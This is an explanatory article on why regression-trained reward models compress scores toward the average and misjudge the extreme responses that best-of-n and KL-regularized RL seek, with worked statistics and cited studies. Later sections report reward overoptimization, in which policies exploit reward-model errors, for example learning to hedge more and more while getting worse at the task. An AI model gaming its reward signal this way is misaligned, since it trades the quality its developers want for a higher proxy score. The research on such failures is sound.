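# Why regression-trained reward models misjudge the extreme behaviours optimizers seek

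## What is a regression-trained reward model, and how is it optimized?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how good the response is. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and they want to score far more responses than people could read. They use the scores to pick the best of several drafts, to filter training data and, above all, to train language models to produce responses that score well. This last use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human judgments, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

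A regression-trained reward model learns to predict the numerical ratings people give to responses, say from 0 to 4. Training brings the model's scores as close to those ratings as it can on average. An optimizer then searches for the responses the model scores highest. The training data contain few responses like these, so the model can be badly wrong about them even if it is accurate on average.

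### From text to a score

A language model ordinarily outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Internally it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into the probabilities. To build a reward model, developers remove the final layer and attach a much smaller one, called a head, that outputs one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the result as

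r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) the hidden state (often the one at the end of the response) and η a list of weights. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, of which there are 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head, so the features themselves shift to suit the task.

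The ratings come from people or from some measured outcome. At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, worked with a dataset in which annotators had graded each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One of their models has five outputs, one per attribute, and another predicts helpfulness alone. Both minimize the mean squared error,

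L = (1/N) Σ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − hᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the rating of response i and N the number of rated responses. A miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one. Where responses look alike to the model but carry different ratings, the score that minimizes this loss is the average of those ratings, which is how squared error comes to pull predictions towards the middle.

In pairwise training, the more common method, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt instead of rating them, and choose the better one, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability of that choice depend only on the difference in scores. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gap of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scored response, and a gap of three points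 to 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, whereas squared-error training determines that constant. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the squared-error loss for a group of responses to one prompt into two terms, one for errors in the responses' relative scores and one for the gap between their mean score and their mean rating. Pairwise training has no counterpart to the second term, so its scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt, while a 3 from a regression-trained model is a predicted rating of 3.

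Whether a reward model is regression-trained, in the sense that matters for its errors, depends on its loss. *PosterReward* (2026), a paper on judging graphic design, instead classifies a group of reward models as "regressive" because each has a head that outputs a number, although all of them learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Who trains reward models this way

In 2024, Wang and colleagues named two regression-trained models, ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, among the top models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their own best model was a hybrid that started from a model fitted to helpfulness ratings and was then trained on pairs of responses.

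Researchers still train reward models by regression. Of the six main open reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, three (ArmoRM, URM and DPA) have heads trained on ratings, and the two researchers also fitted small Qwen3 models to ratings. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a scorer for coding agents. They trained one variant with squared error to predict the fraction of an agent's code that survives into the final merged version, and they used the scores to choose among eight attempts at a task. In *CA-RAG* (2026), which covers generating long documents, experts rate sections between 0 and 1, a small reward model learns those ratings by mean squared error, and reinforcement learning then refines the writing model against the reward model.

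Some reward models use variants of plain regression. *ReasonEdit* (2026) attaches regression heads to a Qwen3.5-4B model to score critiques of edited images, but adds a ranking loss. *WildReward* (2026) learns from four ordered levels of user feedback. It uses ordinal regression, which preserves the order of the levels but, unlike plain squared error on numerical labels, doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal.

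### Gold reward, proxy reward and the tail

Developers want to increase the true quality of responses, called the gold reward, but what they actually increase is the learned score, called the proxy reward. The difference between the two is hard to study because nobody can look up the gold reward of an arbitrary response in deployment.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. This let them optimize against a proxy and check every result against the gold score. Most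 later experiments on overoptimization, the regime in which more proxy reward brings less gold reward, use this design. However, the gold score is itself only a model's output, and the proxies were trained on pairwise comparisons, so squared error alone cannot explain their failures.

The base policy is the language model that generates responses before any optimization, typically one that developers have already trained to follow instructions. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The tail consists of the rare responses at the extreme of a ranking by quality or by score. Unless stated otherwise, "the tail" means the upper tail, which contains the best responses or, if the ranking is by proxy reward, the responses the reward model scores highest.

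### Best-of-n

The simplest optimizer draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the language model.

Let u be the fraction of the base policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a random draw from the base policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the chance that all n draws fall below some level τ is τⁿ. With n = 1,000, the highest-scoring draw is in the top 0.1 percent with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Half the time it outscores at least 99.93 percent of the base policy's responses, and it falls outside the top 1 percent only about four times in 100,000.

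Researchers measure the distance travelled by the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). To compute it, take a response from the optimized policy, ask how many times likelier it is there than under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average over responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n makes a response at level u likelier by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

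KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Undo the logarithm and the responses it selects are, in a typical (geometric-mean) sense, some 370 times likelier than they were.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although papers had long quoted it as exact. They show how loose the bound can get with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can do no more than always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. A sufficient condition is that n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, which is usually true for long free-form answers but not for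 one-word answers.

| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Share of base-policy responses that outscore the winner, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.002% |

The top row is the scale at which the coding-agent scorer chose among attempts. The bottom row is the largest scale at which Gao and colleagues ran the method, to test predictions they had made from runs of up to 1,000 draws.

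### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The other optimizer changes the language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses that scored better than expected more likely. A frozen copy of the base policy serves as an anchor, because the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from it:

average proxy reward − β × (KL divergence from the base policy)

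The coefficient β sets the price of drift. Beirami and colleagues state the known solution to this problem, the policy that an ideal optimizer would reach:

new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It reweights each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and the growth is steeper when β is small. The result depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their ranking. Pairwise training doesn't determine the constant that can be added to all scores for one prompt, but that constant cancels out and affects neither optimizer.

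Nobody computes the tilt directly for a language model, because that would require summing over every possible response. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approach it, and they may stop well short or deviate from the ideal path. Gao and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and let the divergence grow during training. The formula is best read as a description of the policy that would maximize the objective.

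### Where the probability goes

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 base-policy responses to a prompt are ordinary and the reward model gives them a proxy score of 2, while the remaining one in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that it scores 4. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns the unusual kind 63 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least one appears among the draws.

The tilt multiplies the odds of the unusual kind by exp(2/β). At β = 1 that is a factor of 7, which raises the unusual kind from 0.1 percent of responses to 0.7 percent, a change few people would notice. At β = 0.5 the factor is 55 and the share is 5 percent. At β = 0.25 the factor is nearly 3,000 and the share is three quarters. Neither calculation uses the gold reward, so the optimizer shifts the output toward the unusual responses just as quickly whether they really deserve a 4 or are poor work that deserves a 1.

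Real scores are more spread out than this, but a smoother case behaves similarly. Suppose proxy scores under the base policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The tilt shifts the curve upwards by s²/β, which gives a KL divergence from the base policy of s²/(2β²) nats. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The tilt reaches the same average score when β is about 0.31s, with a KL divergence of 5.3 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-n.

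The training set of *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 rated responses. If a single base policy had written all of them, around 14 would fall in the top tenth of a percent for their prompts, almost all for different prompts. An optimizer that selects the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to each prompt will usually select one from that top tenth of a percent. The average squared error over all 13,500 responses could therefore be small even if the scores for responses like those 14 were inaccurate.

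## Why does squared-error fitting pull predictions towards the average?

Suppose ten responses look identical to a reward model, so it must give them all the same score. Raters gave six of them a 4 and the other four a 1. A score of 4 is right for six responses and three points too high for the rest, which makes the mean squared error 3.6. A score of 1 makes it 5.4. The lowest possible error, 2.16, comes from a score of 2.8, the average of the ten ratings, even though no rater gave a 2.8.

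The same holds for any set of ratings. Let Y be the rating, and let x now stand for the prompt and response together, as far as the model's features distinguish them from others. If every response with features x gets the score c, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (c − E[Y | x])²

The first term is the spread of ratings among responses that look alike, and it does not depend on c. The second term is zero when c equals their average rating. The function that minimizes squared error is therefore the conditional mean, f(x) = E[Y | x].

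Parkes, Sobey and Hudson (2021), in *Towards Error Measures Which Influence a Learners Inductive Bias*, point out that absolute error leads to the conditional median instead, which is 4 in the example. They also list conditions for a network's output to approximate the conditional mean, including a large enough network and enough data.

Real reward models meet such conditions only roughly. If a model's scores were true conditional means, its errors would be uncorrelated with them, because further training could remove any correlation. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests this on the scores that reward models give unfinished responses, treating each as a prediction of the finished response's score. The errors were correlated with the predictions, so the predictions were not strictly conditional means.

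### How much narrower the scores are

Each rating is the sum of the score f(x) and a leftover. The leftover averages zero for every x, so it is uncorrelated with the score, and the variances add:

Var(Y) = Var(f) + E[Var(Y | x)]

The last term is the average spread of ratings among responses that look alike. Unless it is zero, scores vary less than ratings. The ratio Var(f)/Var(Y) is R², the share of the variance in ratings that the model explains. At an R² of 0.5, the scores have half the variance of the ratings and 71 percent of their standard deviation.

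R² also gives the size of the error at the extremes. Plot scores against ratings and fit a straight line, and its slope is Cov(f, Y)/Var(Y). Since the leftover is uncorrelated with the score, Cov(f, Y) equals Var(f), so the slope is R². Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive this for linear regression and write it as a bias. Among cases whose true outcome is y, the prediction is off on average by

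(R² − 1)(y − mean)

This is negative above the mean and positive below it, and it grows in proportion to the distance from the mean.

An example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) shows why a less accurate model should give less extreme scores. Suppose all human ratings are 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80 percent of the time. If it answers 0 and 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83, the error falls to 0.16, even though the model has no new information. Most of the frontier models tested on that dataset did not moderate their scores like this, and only a few had a lower squared error on the overall score than a constant guess at the dataset's average.

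### How extremes can be underrated while scores are calibrated

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raters report it exactly, and the reward model has an R² of 0.5. Responses whose true quality is +3 then score +1.5 on average. However, the true quality of all responses that score +1.5 averages +1.5, as predicted.

The two groups contain mostly different responses. Only 1.7 percent of the responses scored +1.5 have a true quality of +3 or better, because responses that good are rare to begin with. Most of the group is of more ordinary quality, and within it the overrated and underrated responses balance out. In symbols,

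E[f | Y = y] = R² · y, but E[Y | f = s] = s

The second equation is calibration, which follows from the conditional mean and does not require a bell curve. Every x that gets the score s has an average rating of s, so all of them together do too.

| R² | Standard deviation of scores | Average score of a response at +3 | Share of responses scored +3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | +2.7 | 1 in 1,300 |
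| 0.75 | 0.87 | +2.25 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | +1.5 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.75 | 1 in a billion |

About 1 response in 740 has a true score of at least +3. A calibrated model with an R² of 0.5 predicts such a score less than a hundredth as often, because the available evidence rarely justifies one.

Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s after finding that the children of unusually tall parents were, on average, only about two thirds as far above the norm as their parents. The parents of unusually tall children are likewise closer to the norm, on average, than their children.

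Because of this, grouping cases by outcome is a poor way to check a predictor. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts sales of thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts for those items were all too high, no matter how good the forecasting was. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead and comparing each group's average outcome with its forecast.

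Grouping cases by outcome can even make a bad forecast look better than the best possible one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes for which the best possible forecast had an R² of one third. They compared it with an "extremist" forecast that added 2.5 to every prediction. Over all cases, the extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. But on the top 5 percent of outcomes, its error was lower, 1.61 against 2.12.

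This effect was central to a 2026 dispute about weather forecasts. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with HRES, a physics-based forecast, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The AI models underestimated record-breaking weather, and did so by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models tend to stay within past extremes, "as if they had an implicit ceiling."

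*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replies that even an ideal conditional-mean forecast would show a growing shortfall on cases picked because they turned out extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) adds that HRES simulates a single future, while an AI model trained on squared error predicts the average of many possible futures. When heat records were broken, HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble (a set of simulations from slightly different starting points) more than 80 percent of the time, which helps it in any test confined to records. These objections seem arithmetically right to me, so the growing shortfall is not evidence of a ceiling, though it does not rule one out.

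### Rater noise and missing information

So far we have treated the ratings as true quality, but real raters are inconsistent. Reward models also lack some of the information they need. Rater inconsistency and missing information lower R² in the same way, but only missing information makes the scores vary less than true quality does.

Let Q be true quality, and let each rating Y be Q plus a random error that averages zero for every response x. The errors cancel in the average, so E[Y | x] = E[Q | x]. With enough data, the model learns the same function from noisy ratings as from perfect ones. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, likewise shows that errors in the labels make a regression line's estimated slope less precise but do not flatten it.

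A developer cannot tell from an R² of 0.5 on held-out ratings whether a reward model's scores understate extremes in true quality. Two models, A and B, could both have this R². Model A's features determine quality exactly, and all the variance it fails to explain is rater noise. Its scores equal true quality, and they are less spread out than the ratings only because noise widens the ratings' spread. Model B was trained on ratings from perfect raters, but its features capture only half of the variation in quality, so it gives a response with a true quality of +3 an average score of +1.5.

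With a second set of ratings, we can estimate how much the model shrinks differences in true quality. If two raters independently grade the same responses, the correlation between their grades estimates the reliability of a rating, which is the share of its variance that reflects quality. The slope of the score on true quality is R² divided by the reliability. With an R² of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.7, the slope is 0.71, so a response 3 points better than average scores about 2.1 points above average. This method does not detect biases that raters share, such as a liking for long answers. Averaging ratings does not remove these biases, and the model learns them as if they were quality.

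A reward model lacks information when its features do not reflect a difference in quality. One of two equally tidy programs may crash when run, and one of two equally well-written summaries may misstate its source. Both responses in each pair then get the same score, somewhere between what the good one and the bad one deserve. More ratings of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimate of that average more precise. *CARMO* (2024) covers the limiting case, a linear reward model whose only feature is unrelated to reward. The model's best prediction for every response is the average reward.

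### Noisy features

A feature may also track quality imperfectly. A network's internal estimate of factual accuracy, for instance, might be right on average but too high for some responses and too low for others. Ting gives the factor by which such noise flattens a regression line:

1 / (1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²)

where σₓ is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_range that of the feature's true values. If the true values vary ten times as much as the noise, the line keeps 99 percent of its slope. At three times it keeps 90 percent, and when the two are equal it keeps half. Ting's simulation used exact labels and evenly spread true values, so neither label noise nor a shortage of extreme cases can explain the flattening. A larger training set does not remove it.

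Ting calls this a bias, and it is one when cases are grouped by their true value. But if the noise is the same in training and in use, and all the variables follow a bell curve, the flattened line is exactly the conditional mean given the noisy feature. Its predictions are then calibrated, and the noise is another form of missing information. Calibration fails when the noise changes. For example, if a model learns from features with as much noise as signal and then scores responses whose features are exact, it still scores a response at +3 as +1.5, but every response it scores +1.5 is now really at +3.

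### Weight penalties and early stopping

Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting accidents of the data. The standard version for squared error is the ridge penalty. With a single feature z and a weight w, it minimizes

Σ(yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + λw²

The penalized weight equals the unpenalized weight multiplied by S/(S + λ), where S = Σzᵢ² measures how much data there is about the feature. With many features, the same formula applies separately to each independent direction in which they vary.

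Suppose λ is 100. A common feature with S = 10,000 keeps 99 percent of its weight. A trait present in only 25 responses, coded 1 there and 0 elsewhere, has S = 25 and keeps 20 percent. If that trait adds two points to quality, the model adds only 0.4 points to its prediction.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from a weight of zero and takes t steps of size η, the weight reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − ηS)ᵗ of its final value. With η = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the common feature is fully learned, while the rare trait's weight has reached 22 percent of its final value. In a pretrained network, the features also change during training, so the formula describes a newly attached linear head better than it describes the whole model.

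Unlike missing information, these two causes can push scores below the conditional mean. When they do, calibration also fails, and responses with the rare good trait turn out better than their scores. The penalty can still be useful, because a weight estimated from 25 responses may be far too high by chance.

### Rare extremes and the top of the scale

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) describes how having few training examples of a value adds to the pull towards the average. The paper's models predict the wealth of places in Africa from satellite images, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model was trained on one image of a place at 80 and thousands of similar images of places near 70, it will predict close to 70 for the next place at 80.

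Rarity alone does not necessarily pull predictions for extreme cases towards the average. If the features clearly distinguish these cases and the model is flexible enough, their conditional mean is the correct high value. But that value is hard to estimate from a few cases, and errors on them barely affect the average loss, as *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin, 2024) shows for unusually large inputs.

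A rating scale with a top mark compresses the labels before training. On a scale from 0 to 4, a good response and a superb one may both get a 4, and no loss function can recover the difference from those labels. Rating errors also stop cancelling out near the top, because raters can only err downwards. If three of four raters give a deserved 4 and the fourth gives a 3, the average is 3.75. A model that predicts the conditional mean will predict a 4 only if all the responses that look like the one being scored got a 4, so it underrates top-marked responses on average whenever any uncertainty remains.

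### Measured compression

Pettersson and colleagues measured the pull towards the average in a neural network trained with squared error to predict wealth. They used data from about 69,000 survey clusters, each of 20 to 30 households, in 30 African countries. On places held out of training, the network's R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope of predicted on actual wealth averaged 0.79. At that slope, the network underestimates the wealth of a place 40 points above average by about 8 points.

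The slope is close to R², as the theory predicts. Dividing R² by this slope gives the slope of true wealth against predicted wealth, which is about 0.95, so places predicted to be 10 points above average are really about 9.5 points above. The network's predictions were therefore nearly calibrated and, if anything, slightly too extreme. Nearly all of their compression is what a conditional mean should show. The team also trained networks with a loss that penalizes bias within each fifth of the wealth distribution. This raised the slope of predicted against true wealth to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

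Koo and Kim (2020), in *Empirical Strategy for Stretching Probability Distribution in Neural-network-based Regression*, trained small networks on artificial data with noisy inputs and labels from 0 to 1, using several standard losses. When the labels followed a bell-shaped distribution, the top 5 percent began at 0.80. The average prediction in the top 1 percent ranged from about 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the loss and the noise. Squared error was among the better standard losses in this test, so switching to another standard loss does not by itself prevent predictions from being compressed towards the average.

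The average of an AI weather ensemble estimates the conditional mean. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-breaking heat, this average had a root-mean-square error of 1.4 to 2.9 °C, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. The average of the physics-based ensemble did worse, at 2.8 to 4.1 °C. Muted predictions can still carry a lot of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models mostly had more potential than physics-based ones to predict extremes accurately.

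Evidence from tasks closer to reward modelling is harder to attribute to squared error. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a language model used what fans had written about an experience to predict their ratings of it on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Fan's actual rating | Number of fans | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | +1.20 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | −1.64 |
| 9–10 | 4,951 | −0.76 |

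The errors have the signs expected from regression toward the mean, but the largest is in the 7–8 band, whereas a constant slope would put it further from the average. The predictions were also too low when grouped by predicted rating, with a predicted 6 corresponding to an actual rating of about 7. A conditional mean would not have this error. The ranking was still good, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual ratings.

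*RewardVerse* (2026) compares the scores of six video reward models with human ratings, after converting all of them to a scale from 1 to 5. Most models' scores covered only a narrow part of the scale or were shifted away from the human ratings. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 gave mostly low scores, whereas VisionReward and VideoScore-v2 gave many near the top. Only Q-Scorer's scores were spread fairly broadly and continuously. Squared error can explain scores that cluster around the right average, but not scores that bunch at one end when the human ratings don't. Those shifts must have another cause, such as different training data, different scales or the conversion itself.

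### Where the training data run out

The discussion so far covers responses that resemble some of the training data. For other responses, the loss doesn't determine the score. Parkes and colleagues illustrate this with two curves that nearly coincide for inputs between 0 and 10 and separate above 10. A model trained only on inputs below 10 would have about the same error whichever curve it followed. Which curve it follows depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the course of training.

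The score rises for as long as a feature with a positive weight grows. Suppose the average rating in the training data rises steadily from 1.8 for responses of 100 words to 3.3 for responses of 600 words. A straight line through those points gives a 3,000-word response a score of 10.5, although the scale stops at 4. A network whose features level off might give it 3.4, and one whose scores turn downward beyond the training range might give it 1. All three could fit the training data equally well, and the true quality of the long response could be anything from 0 to 4.

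The compression formula describes averages over the population that supplied the training data, so it can't be used to predict the score of an unfamiliar response. The reward model may score a poor unfamiliar response higher than any response in the training set.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather beyond local records and found that they forecast it too often in some cases and too rarely in others. Two days ahead, two of the ensembles forecast heat well beyond the old record about two thirds as often as it occurred, and the other two forecast it more than twice as often. Ten days ahead, one ensemble forecast comparable wind records nearly seven times as often as they occurred. These ensembles predict a range of outcomes instead of a single average, so squared error does not explain the errors. The heat figures rest on only 28 cases, and a local record may resemble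 training data from elsewhere in the world.

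## Does the compression matter if the ranking survives?

If a reward model shrinks every score towards the average by the same proportion, the order of the responses stays the same and optimizers behave almost as they would with uncompressed scores. Compression matters when it is stronger near the top of the scale, or stronger for some kinds of response than for others.

### When every score shrinks alike

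Because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, no strictly increasing transformation can change its choice. If three drafts deserve 1, 2 and 3 and the reward model gives them 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the third draft wins either way. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the winner as

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

where u is again the fraction of the base policy's responses that a response outscores, and Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at that level. The scores enter only through u, which is a rank. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

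Some variants of best-of-n depend on the scores themselves, not only on their ranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version that picks one of the n drafts at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is a draft's score and λ is the temperature. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

Training with a KL penalty works similarly. With halved scores the objective becomes

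½r − β·KL = ½(r − 2β·KL)

and the ½ in front does not change which policy maximizes it. Halving all scores is therefore the same as doubling β. A developer who tunes β by trial and error will absorb a uniform compression without noticing it. A developer who keeps an old β with a new, more compressed reward model will get a policy that moves less. For bell-curve scores, halving the spread cuts the optimal policy's KL divergence to a quarter.

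A single β can't correct compression that differs between prompts. If scores shrink by half on coding prompts but not at all on poetry prompts, the penalty is in effect twice as strong for code.

### Normalization within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, removes even this difference. It samples several responses to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages, which determine how strongly training pushes each response up or down:

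advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

*ViRA* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all scores in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups with scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, which both get advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Halving all scores under GRPO therefore has no effect, unlike doubling β, because the KL penalty is weighed against standardized scores.

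Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback, because a narrow spread may be accurate. Scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 may mean that the responses are about equally good, but the division turns these small differences into large ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. If true quality within a group has a variance of 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 0.09, noise accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the advantages.

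Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division. Removing it raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The writing tasks used a pairwise reward model, so the problem is not limited to models trained with squared error.

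### Scores that flatten near the top

Normalization can't undo the compression because, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, centering and standardizing remove only shifts and changes of scale. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the reward model gives them 1, 2, 2.9 and 3. After standardizing, the best response's advantage exceeds the runner-up's by only 0.12, compared with 0.89 under the deserved scores, so training pushes the two up almost equally.

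Best-of-n would still pick the right response here, because the order survives. However, real scores contain small errors from things like phrasing, length or accidents of training, and these errors need not shrink when the gaps do. Suppose excellent responses deserve 4 and good ones 3.5, and flattening puts them at 3.92 and 3.88. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the excellent response beats a good one 61 percent of the time, whereas with the full gap it would almost always win.

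Good responses are also more common than excellent ones. If a pool contains ten good responses and one excellent one, the excellent one now scores highest only 16 percent of the time, not much better than the 9 percent expected from a random draw.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of near-ties. Reward models scored answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. ArmoRM, which learned from ratings, scored all eight names between 0.031 and 0.084. It scored Novak Djokovic twice as high as Hsieh Su-wei, although both had won a title. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored 0.035, above two of the real winners. Skywork V1, a pairwise model, had a much wider range of scores but also ranked Sock above one of the winners.

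A policy can learn to exploit such errors if they follow a pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs, 80 percent of which rewarded following instructions and 20 percent hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained against it followed instructions better at first, but then hedged more and more and got worse at the task. Treating close scores as ties reduced the hedging.

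Counting near-ties as ties also helped with ArmoRM itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.2 percent on the MATH benchmark before training. With the stronger of two KL penalties, training on ArmoRM's raw scores lowered this to 20.8 percent, while counting near-ties as ties lowered it only to 45.1 percent. Both post-training figures are averages of three runs, and the raw-score runs varied widely. With another reward model, Skywork V2, counting near-ties as ties lowered the average from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because one run failed.

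Exact ties become more common as a policy improves and more of its responses reach the maximum score. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions and scores it against lists of criteria, the share of groups in which all responses tied rose from 2.8 percent in the first pass through the data to 7.7 percent in the third. By then, 85 percent of the ties were at the maximum score. A tied group provides no training signal in GRPO because every advantage is zero. However, most of these ties may not have hidden meaningful differences between responses. When a language model compared tied responses directly, in both orders, it produced usable preferences in only 90 of 847 groups.

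### When some kinds of response shrink more than others

Unequal compression can change the ranking even when the scores contain no random error. Suppose half of the base policy's responses to a prompt are conventional and half are unusual, and true quality in each half is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model has seen many conventional responses and explains 90 percent of the variance in their quality, but only 20 percent for unusual responses. Its scores are conditional means, so within each half a response's score is, on average, its true quality multiplied by R², the share of variance explained.

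| | Conventional | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Average score of a response at +2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average score of a response at +3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Share with true quality above 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Share with a score above 2 | 1.75% | 0.0004% |

An unusual response with a true quality of 3 typically scores 0.6, while a conventional response with a true quality of 2 typically scores 1.8. The two kinds are equally likely to have a true quality above 2, but conventional responses are about 4,500 times as likely to score above 2.

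Best-of-n magnifies the difference. In a pool of 50 conventional and 50 unusual responses, the truly best response is unusual half the time, but the highest-scoring one is unusual in only about one pool in 200. Neither changing β nor normalizing the whole group can correct this, because the group contains both kinds of response and each kind needs a different correction.

### Lost information or a bad decision?

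If the scores are true conditional means, the reward model is not biased against unusual responses, and developers have no reason to stretch those responses' scores. Choosing the highest score is then the best possible use of the available information. Unusual responses that score 0.6 have an average true quality of 0.6, so picking one over a conventional response that scores 1.8 would lose 1.2 points on average.

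In the mixed pool, the highest-scoring response has an average true quality of about 2.1. Perfect scores would raise that to 2.5. The 0.4-point gap exists because the model can't distinguish good unusual responses from bad ones, and rescaling the scores can't close it. The same reasoning applies to KL-regularized training. If each score is the correct average of true quality given everything the model can distinguish, replacing true quality with the score does not change the expected value of any policy that relies on the same distinctions.

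Stretching the scores to undo the shrinkage would make matters worse. If each score were true quality plus noise, with R² unchanged for each kind of response, about 19 percent of unusual responses would score above 2, compared with 3 percent of conventional ones. Unusual responses that scored 5 would have an average true quality of only 1.

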